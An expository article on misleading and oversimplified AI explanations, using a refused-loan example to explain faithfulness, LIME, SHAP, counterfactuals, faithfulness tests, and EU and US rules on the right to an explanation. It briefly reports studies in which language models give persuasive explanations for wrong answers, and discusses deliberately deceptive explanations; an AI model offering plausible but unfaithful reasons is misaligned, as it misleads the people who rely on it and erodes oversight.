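# Misleading and oversimplified AI explanations, the duty to acknowledge their limits, and audit trails

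## What an AI explanation is, how it can mislead, and who must answer for it

An AI explanation is any account a person receives of why an AI system produced a particular output. It may be a sentence in a letter that refuses a loan, a row of numbers beside a medical risk score, or a paragraph in which a chatbot justifies its own answer. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to make or recommend decisions. These systems are usually built around a model, which is a mathematical function that developers fit to past data. The model turns inputs, such as an applicant's income, into an output, such as a credit score. Many models are too complex for anyone to follow step by step, and the research field that tries to explain them is called explainable AI, or XAI.

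Researchers were trying to make AI systems explain themselves before the term "explainable AI" (XAI) existed. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) trace the effort back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a sizeable explanation component. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, XAI became a formal research enterprise through a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Martens and colleagues argue that a poor explanation can do harm by leading people into wrong decisions or by helping someone manipulate them. Afroogh and colleagues go further and call the project of explaining opaque models after the fact paradoxical.

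### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have both a stable job and enough savings, and rejects everyone else. It rejects a woman who has neither. Real credit models are far more complicated, but this one is simple enough to show exactly what an explanation would have to contain. Even so, the lender can mislead her in three ways.

The lender might write, "We refused you because you have moved house too often," even though its model does not use addresses. An explanation is faithful when it matches what actually produced the output, so this one is unfaithful. The applicant could stay at the same address for two years, apply again and get the same refusal. Martens and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a lender cites "employment stability" although its model does not use it. They also point out that an AI system is more than its model, since operators add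 business rules, blacklists and guard rails. A letter can therefore describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the decision, if a blacklist entry caused the refusal.

Or the lender might write, "Your savings are too low." This is true, and the model does check savings. She spends a year saving, applies again without a stable job, and the model rejects her again. The explanation is oversimplified because it leaves out something its reader needs to draw correct conclusions. Whether a sentence has this fault depends on who reads it. For a neighbour with a stable job and no savings, the same sentence would contain everything he needs.

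Afroogh and colleagues use a related term, completeness, for the extent to which an explanation gives enough detail about a model's variables and values for someone to understand what the model is doing. They report that Hoffman reviewed 34 XAI systems published between 2019 and 2021 and found most of the explanations shallow and inadequate. But an applicant does not need this kind of completeness, and more detail can serve her worse. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same article, describe a lender who sends a rejected applicant the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

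A better letter would read: "We would have approved you if you had had both a stable job and enough savings." This states the rule accurately and in full, but she may still misread it as proof that she could not repay a loan, and give up on every other lender. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can predict well from stand-ins for the real causes, in which case an account of how it works is a poor guide to the person it scored.

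Readers also apply a correct explanation to cases it does not cover. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who sees how much each feature contributed to a patient's score and takes this as a guide to what would happen if treatment changed one of those features. It also discusses counterfactual explanations, which name a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. People who act on such an explanation tacitly assume that it would still hold if their other circumstances shifted a little. That assumption is fairly safe for a rule as simple as the lender's, but it may be wrong for a complex model, even if the explanation was correct for the specific inputs it described.

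Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, similarly distinguish failures of the system from failures in users' inferences. They insist that the two overlap and can amplify each other, and the loan letters support this. If most applicants misread a sentence in the same way, it is fair to say that the sentence lacked something, and the lender becomes responsible for the failure instead of the reader.

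### Faithful and plausible

The sentence about moving house is plausible. It would probably satisfy the applicant, because it sounds like something a lender would care about. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it fits human reasoning, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's decision process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. When a model reaches a wrong answer through bad reasoning, a faithful explanation gives an attentive reader a chance to spot the mistake. The danger is an explanation that is convincing but has little to do with what drove the output.

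Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in which people often found the models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues fear that this feeds automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI recommendation when it is wrong. How plausible an explanation seems also depends on who is judging it. In a medical case, technical vocabulary may convince a layperson, while a doctor sees flawed reasoning in the same text.

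Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody can directly observe how a large model reaches its decision, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic and that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. A graded standard is sensible for research but awkward for the applicant, who has to decide whether to spend a year saving.

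A faithful explanation can also be useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that merely repeats the output, such as "We refused you because the model's result was a refusal."

### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. For the lender's model, the global explanation is the rule. The local explanations differ between applicants. The woman failed on both counts, and her neighbour failed only on savings. If he tells her, correctly, that the lender refused him over his savings, she would be wrong to conclude that the lender considers only savings, because his explanation is local.

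A single decision can also have several correct explanations, so someone has to choose which to give. In an example from a preprint by Martens and colleagues, a bank truthfully writes to a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. The bank deliberately withholds a shorter explanation that is also true, which is that its model would have approved a man with the same record.

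### Deception with and without intent

That bank means to deceive, but explanations often leave readers with false beliefs without anyone intending it. Tekkesinoglu's taxonomy in *When Explanations Deceive* (2026) covers both situations. Unintentional deception comes from the limits of explanation methods and from human factors such as cognitive bias. Intentional deception works through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Tekkesinoglu places a grey area between the two, where an organisation knows the limits of its method and wilfully ignores them, or exploits them when it suits.

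Any of these could put the sentence "Your savings are too low" into the applicant's letter:

- The lender's software may be able to return only one factor, which is a limit of the method.
- A clerk who has always believed that savings matter most may look no further, which is human bias.
- The lender may have learned from complaints that one-factor letters mislead people who fail on both counts, and keep sending them because they are short and cheap. Here the organisation's interest is at work, and the case falls in the grey area.
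- It may leave out the job on purpose, in the hope that she will open a savings account with it.

The four letters look identical to her. Tekkesinoglu concludes that practitioners, auditors and regulators also have difficulty telling strategic misuse from a good-faith choice of method.

Günther and colleagues stress that their mathematical results on uninformative explanations hold whether the provider is cooperative or cheating, and that better presentation cannot restore information an explanation never contained. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) note that designers use social science to learn which explanations people find most satisfying, whether or not those explanations are informative. They investigate the danger that others will exploit this knowledge to generate deceptive explanations.

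### The parties and what they need

The woman is the affected person. To contest the decision, she needs to know what would change the result and whether the decision rests on an error or on unlawful grounds. The lender is the operator, the organisation that uses the AI system in its work. It has to justify refusals to its customers and notice when the system goes wrong. It may have bought the system from a provider, the organisation that builds it or puts it on the market. The provider's engineers want detailed information about the model's behaviour so that they can fix it.

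The lender may have an overseer, a credit officer who sees each recommendation and accepts or overrules it. An overseer most needs some sign when a particular recommendation is wrong. A reviewer (a regulator, an auditor, a court or an internal team) examines the decision afterwards, perhaps years later, and needs material they can check.

One explanation rarely serves every audience. Martens and colleagues observe that the detail developers want may overwhelm everyone else, while a simplified version may not meet a regulator's needs. In an example from their preprint, a credit officer overseeing a model receives importance scores for 20 features and does not understand them. Believing that income is the only real ground for refusal, the officer ignores the model, which would have improved the lender's decisions. This is the opposite of overreliance, the mistake of accepting a wrong recommendation,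 which discussions of misleading explanations usually focus on.

It is not obvious who should answer for a bad explanation, because the provider may have supplied the explanation tool, the operator chose to use it, and the overseer let the result through. At present, much of the burden falls on end-users, who have to assess the quality of explanations for themselves, as Martens and colleagues write in the preprint. They side with legal proposals that would instead make developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance.

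Here, "operator" means only the organisation that uses the AI system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls that organisation the deployer and uses "operator" more broadly. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the term covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as an overarching category for all the primary actors. The EU amended the Act in 2026. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

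Reviewers depend on records as well as explanations. A log is a series of time-stamped entries that software adds as it runs, such as when an application arrives or the model returns a score. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that links what the system did to the system's versions and settings and to the people who approved the result.

### Five views and five disputed questions

There are five main views on what to do about misleading explanations. Many XAI researchers accept complex models as long as a separate method explains each decision afterward, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Courts and credit regulators start from the applicant, to whom the lender must give a short, true reason whatever model it uses. Some critics would allow only interpretable models for such decisions, meaning models that a person can follow from input to output without a separate explanation. Others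 would allow opaque models but impose an acknowledgment duty, which requires operators to state that they used AI and what its output or explanation cannot show. A fifth group considers records more important than explanations and wants operators to keep audit trails that reviewers can check.

The choice among these views depends largely on five questions of fact. The first is whether a short explanation of a complex model can be true. If it cannot, explaining decisions afterwards is a weak safeguard and the case for interpretable models is stronger. The second is whether the reasons language models give are the real ones, since these models can produce a fluent reason for anything. The third is whether an outsider can find out that an explanation is false. If not, a legal right to a true reason is of little use. The fourth is whether explanations and warnings help people catch errors, since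 that is how they protect people. The fifth is whether an audit trail lets a reviewer establish what happened, since it is useful only if it does.

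## The view that a decision can be explained after it is made

Supporters of post-hoc explanation would let the lender use whatever model predicts repayment best and work out the reasons for each refusal afterwards. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the standard argument. A simple model is its own best explanation because a person can read it, but on large modern datasets the most accurate models are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. Explaining one of these requires a second, simpler model that approximates it.

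The gain in accuracy may be small but steady. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained several models to predict whether shipments of medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea. Over 100 random splits of the data, a random forest, which combines 300 decision trees, classified 86.8% of unseen shipments correctly on average. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, averaged 84.3%. With a gap of that size, a lender deciding 100,000 applications would get 2,500 more of them right. One freight dataset cannot show how common such gaps are, and critics of complex models doubt that they are common.

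Loan applicants need reasons for a decision, whatever model the lender uses. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that an explanation should help a person understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result. They think none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. Even the small neural network in their experiments had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of them would be no use to an applicant.

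Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts the objection that a simplified account of a complicated model must be partly false, but argues that this does not rule out post-hoc explanation. A completely accurate account of an opaque model would be as opaque as the model. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models, as long as they know where the simplification departs from the truth and keep testing what follows from it. Oh calls this standard "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the explanation's users acknowledge. Oh also answers Rudin, a prominent critic of post-hoc methods, by pointing out that an interpretable model is also a simplification, of the world rather than of another model.

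Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained models on images of pancreatic tissue and used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The results suggested that fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, were linked to the disease. The researchers then measured the distances and found that islets lie closer to fat cells in diabetic patients. The explanation only had to suggest a hypothesis, because a separate measurement could test it.

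Oh limits the argument to scientific work with accessible models and does not address ethical obligations. The argument applies only partly to lending. The refused applicant has only a letter and cannot test the model herself, so someone else has to do it for her.

Post-hoc methods are nevertheless widely used outside science. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, medicine, detecting discrimination, and recourse (advice on how to get a better decision next time) as uses. Debugging is the least disputed of these. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who reject explaining opaque models to the public, accept that the tools are useful for debugging.

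### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the complex model only in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by changing some of its features at random.
2. Run the copies through the model and record each score.
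3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that its errors are smallest on the copies with the most weight.

The coefficients of the fitted model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

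Here $f$ is the complex model, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, $z$ is an altered copy of the case $x$, and $z'$ is the same copy in a form people can read. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close $z$ is to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity to keep the explanation short.

The lender's model has only two inputs, so there are four possible applicants and no need to sample. Write 1 for having a job or savings and 0 for lacking them. Give the refused woman's own profile a weight of 1, the two profiles that differ from hers in one respect a weight of 1/2, and the profile that differs in both a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting sum is then

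$$g = -\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{job} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{savings}$$

According to this explanation, a job and savings count equally in favour of approval. The size of the coefficients depends on how quickly the weights fall. If each change cut the weight to a tenth instead of a half, both coefficients would be 1/11. The fit is also slightly off in her own case, where it gives −1/9 and the model gives 0.

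Ribeiro and colleagues showed that such a list of coefficients can help a developer improve a model. Their classifier sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy on a new collection of websites was 57.3%, compared with 69.0% for a version trained after the researchers removed many of these features by hand. A developer can change the model and measure its accuracy again, so a wrong explanation is much less dangerous there than in a letter to an applicant.

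### SHAP: dividing a difference in scores

Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights were a matter of rough judgement, and that its explanations need not add up to the model's actual output. Their alternative, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. They showed that only one way of giving each feature a number has three properties:

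- The numbers add up exactly to the output, once a baseline is included.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall.

The calculation is easiest to follow with a reference applicant. Start with the reference applicant's features and switch them one at a time to those of the refused applicant, noting how far the score moves at each switch. The result depends on the order of switching, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The value for feature $i$ is

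$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already switched, and $v(S)$ is the model's score at that point. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

For the loan, take as reference an applicant with both a job and savings, whose score is 1. The refused woman has neither, and her score is 0. Switching only the job gives an applicant with savings and no job, who scores 0. Switching only the savings also gives 0. The four scores are therefore 1, 0, 0 and 0, and there are two orders:

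| Order of switching | Effect of the job | Effect of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Job first, then savings | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Savings first, then job | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Average | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The formula gives the same result. With two features, each fraction is ½, so the value for the job is ½(0 − 1) + ½(0 − 0) = −½.

Her score is one point below the reference, and SHAP attributes half of that point to her lack of a job and half to her lack of savings. These values divide up the existing difference and do not predict what would happen if she found a job.

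The values also depend on whom she is compared with. Common versions of SHAP use an average over many people instead of one person. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, the average score would be 1/4, and each of her features would receive −1/8. If she were compared with her neighbour, who has a job but no savings and was also refused, both values would be 0 because their scores are the same.

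The same thing happens with realistic credit records. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payments contributed most to the low score. Credit use became the leading factor when they kept the applicant and model the same but restricted the comparison to passing applicants with more similar payment histories.

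Banks have a practical interest in this because US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), all at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed generating these reasons with Baseline Shapley, the version that uses a single reference applicant, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the procedure, the lender first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then calculates each factor's share of the gap between the applicant and an approved profile, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

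Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice has to tell applicants where they fell short of the standard. The procedure allows this, but the Wells Fargo researchers' illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. With 20 features, there are more than a million. In *Position*, Guo, Wu and Yiu consider exact SHAP infeasible for large language models, where every fragment of text counts as a feature. In practice, software samples the combinations. For their 47 features, Balfaqih and Arief sampled 400 combinations per shipment and averaged over 25 background shipments, which took 10,000 runs of the model for each explanation. They checked their program on logistic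 regression, where an exact formula exists, and its values matched those from the formula almost perfectly.

### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest different outcome

In a counterfactual explanation from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells someone refused with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. A computer finds such a change by searching for an altered input $x'$ that solves

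$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The target $y'$ is the score the applicant needs. The first term is large when the altered input misses the target, and $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the altered input and the real one. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step, which makes missing the target more and more costly, until the score is close enough. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

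$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies between people. An extra £1,000 of income counts for little if incomes vary widely. This distance also favours solutions that change only a few features, which makes them easier to put into a letter.

In the loan example, each changed feature counts as a distance of 1. The woman's nearest approved profile has a job and savings, so it is at a distance of 2 and the explanation has to mention both. Her neighbour needs only savings, so the nearest approved profile is at a distance of 1.

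The choice of distance affects which changes an explanation proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search proposed raising one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the search kept earlier grades within a normal range and changed exam scores instead.

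For Black students, the search also produced counterfactuals that changed their race to white. These showed that the model's predictions depended on race, which is evidence a person contesting a decision would want. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the decision was independent of race, because it describes only some of the features the decision depends on.

A person may also be unable to make the nearest change, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals. Researchers have since tried to make each counterfactual more dependable. Günther and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper that a counterfactual is informative about the model if it states the range of inputs within which it holds.

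### Testing an explanation for faithfulness

The most direct way to test whether an approximate reason is acceptable is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten features for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. Models that simple can be understood without LIME, so researchers also need tests for models they cannot read.

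Researchers usually run a deletion test, in which they neutralise the features that the explanation ranks highest, for instance by replacing them with average values, and measure how far the output moves. When Balfaqih and Arief did this to SHAP's top five features, the predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features.

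Replacing a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a shipment is going to Zambia, with its average gives a value that no real shipment can have, such as 7%. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn from real shipments. The gap remained, with 19.3 points for SHAP and 17.9 for LIME against 5.9 for random features. This is good evidence that both methods found features the models used, though it applies more to rankings across many shipments than to the explanation of any single one.

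Deletion tests need to compare removing the top-ranked features with removing random ones. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a fidelity score of about 0.62 for one model built from decision trees, whether the test removed the top 3 features or 82 of them. The score alone doesn't show whether the top 3 had all the influence or the test could not tell important features from unimportant ones.

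An insertion test does the reverse, starting from a blank input and restoring the highest-ranked features first. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports both tests on 30 series of sales data. SHAP's order beat a random order on both tests, but its advantage varied greatly between series. That variation would matter to a lender, because a method that is faithful on average can still give a particular applicant an unfaithful explanation. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses a deletion test to check a method related to SHAP on language models that read tables.

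Researchers also rerun an explanation method on the same case to see whether the explanation stays the same. LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so their explanations can differ between runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) ran LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method called DiCE 50 times each on every case.

An explanation method can give the same explanation on every run and still be wrong about what drove the decision. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an example from systems that detect attacks on computer networks. On two of its datasets, standard LIME produced the same leading features on every run. Yet for the neural networks in the study, the correlation between the importance LIME gave a feature and the effect of replacing that feature averaged 0.28, compared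 with 0.63 for SHAP.

A stricter version of the test also retrains the model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same 30,000 credit card accounts, changing only the random starting point. The models were about equally good at predicting default, but how consistently SHAP ranked a variable depended on how important the variable was. Balfaqih and Arief measured the overlap between top-five lists on a scale where two lists sharing four features score 0.67. Retrained tree models averaged about 0.8, while the smallest neural network averaged only 0.38.

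The average overlap between different kinds of model was 0.44, although their accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. Since the deletion test had shown that the explanations tracked features the models used, Balfaqih and Arief concluded that the models relied on different things. A lender that replaces its model with an equally accurate one may therefore have to give the same applicant different reasons, and each set of reasons could be faithful to the model it explains.

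These tests can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight measures of faithfulness and proved that any two of three widely used ones can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the explanations, which do not specify exactly what they claim about the model. A list of important features might mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it.

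The explanation "Your savings are too low" fails a deletion test, because savings alone would not get the refused woman the loan. It passes a sufficiency test, because her lack of savings is enough for the model to refuse her even when she is given the reference applicant's job. An explanation that cites both her job and her savings passes both tests.

Shanklin and colleagues would choose between such tests based on the explanation's purpose. A reviewer who wants to know whether the lender had a valid ground for refusal could accept the sufficiency test, but an applicant who is about to spend a year saving needs the deletion test.

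## The view of courts and credit regulators that people are owed a short and true reason

Courts and credit regulators require lenders to give an applicant a reason that is short enough to understand and true to what happened to her application. They mostly leave the lender free to choose its model and explanation method, but the lender remains responsible for giving such a reason even if its model is too complex to yield one.

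In the European Union, the standard comes mainly from two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

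Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

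The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law when national courts ask it to, settled much of this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her finances too weak.

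CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score.

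That ruling became final, but the agency gave CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, turned down her request, saying the agency had already done enough. She then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

There the case took a stranger turn. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the agency's information was false. What CK had received showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay even €10 a month. The court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose, and the expert drew up a minimum list:

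- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, which would require the agency to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

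CK would have learned very little from "equal weighting" even if it had been true. In the loan example, a job and savings count equally, and both LIME and SHAP give them equal numbers. An applicant who learns only this cannot tell whether she needs one of them or both.

### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked how much of this the GDPR demands. In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU first compared the wording of Article 15(1)(h) in different languages. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" emphasise usefulness, the Romanian one relevance, and the Spanish and Polish ones importance. The English and German words can also mean easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

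The Court reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to give their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case.

According to paragraph 58, the explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" rules out a merely plausible account. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 59, an organisation cannot meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, so the expert's formula would not have been an explanation by itself. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her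 data the system used, and the organisation must explain the system even if it is complex.

Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which may allow an explanation to be both short and true. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. For the refused loan applicant, such an explanation would be the letter that names both a stable job and enough savings.

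However, a counterfactual alone may not always be enough. Paragraph 62 alone might permit the letter from Martens and colleagues' bank, which concealed from a woman that the model would have approved a man with the same record. The letter would fail under paragraph 61 because it does not disclose that the model used her sex.

The Court held that if the agency had never sent CK the credit profile that the phone company used, she could demand it under her ordinary right to see her data. She was also owed an explanation of the difference between that profile and the contradictory result the agency had given her. Under paragraph 65, the agency had to explain how it arrived at the "actual" profile, if the Vienna court established that there was one.

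Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret. The court held in paragraph 75 that EU law does not allow a state to fix the outcome in advance. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

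In CK's case, the Vienna court had warned that the right to an explanation would be useless if nobody could verify the answers, since any organisation could then provide incorrect information. The CJEU confirmed that people can check whether their personal data are correct, but it did not give them a general right to the material needed to test an explanation. A person who suspects that her explanation is false may need an authority or court to examine how the decision was made, and how well anyone can do that depends on the technology as much as the law.

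The judgment also covers only decisions under Article 22. The CJEU had read that article broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. As Górski describes it, an outside agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. But a lender may fall outside the article if its credit officer actually weighs each case.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

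Article 86 of the EU AI Act would help applicants in that position, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when an operator bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and credit scoring. Only the Annex's entry on critical infrastructure is excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

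It is hard to say whether the right in Article 86 already applies. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, under remedies, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, states that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. On this reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

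Two other provisions make that reading doubtful in practice. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, has been postponed. Someone invoking Article 86 now could answer that Annex III identifies the systems well enough without Article 6(2). The amended Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The only exceptions are the Act's outright prohibitions and a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

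Article 86 formally applies, but a person relying on it against a private company in December 2026 would probably fail. A lender that uses its model today and never changes it significantly could remain outside Article 86 even after December 2027.

A borrower may not need Article 86, which applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that for credit, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026. It entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how a lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of automated processing and its effect on the decision. Automated processing need only be "involved", so consumers keep this right even when a credit officer takes part.

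Górski may go slightly too far in treating Article 86 as inapplicable to credit scoring, because the words "to the extent" leave room for any right that Article 86 grants and the directive does not. But the directive is the more promising route for the woman in the loan example.

### Specific principal reasons in the United States

The duty to give reasons is much older in American credit law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, sets the rules for how lenders notify people of a refusal. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

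Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the statement must be specific and give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not merely say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

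Telling the refused woman only that "your savings are too low" would break these rules, because her lack of a job was just as much a reason for the refusal. The same explanation would be lawful for her neighbour, who lacks only savings.

The commentary also suggests ways for lenders to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed, or among all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The choice of comparison group can change the reasons, as it does in a SHAP calculation, so two lenders with identical models may lawfully give the same person different reasons.

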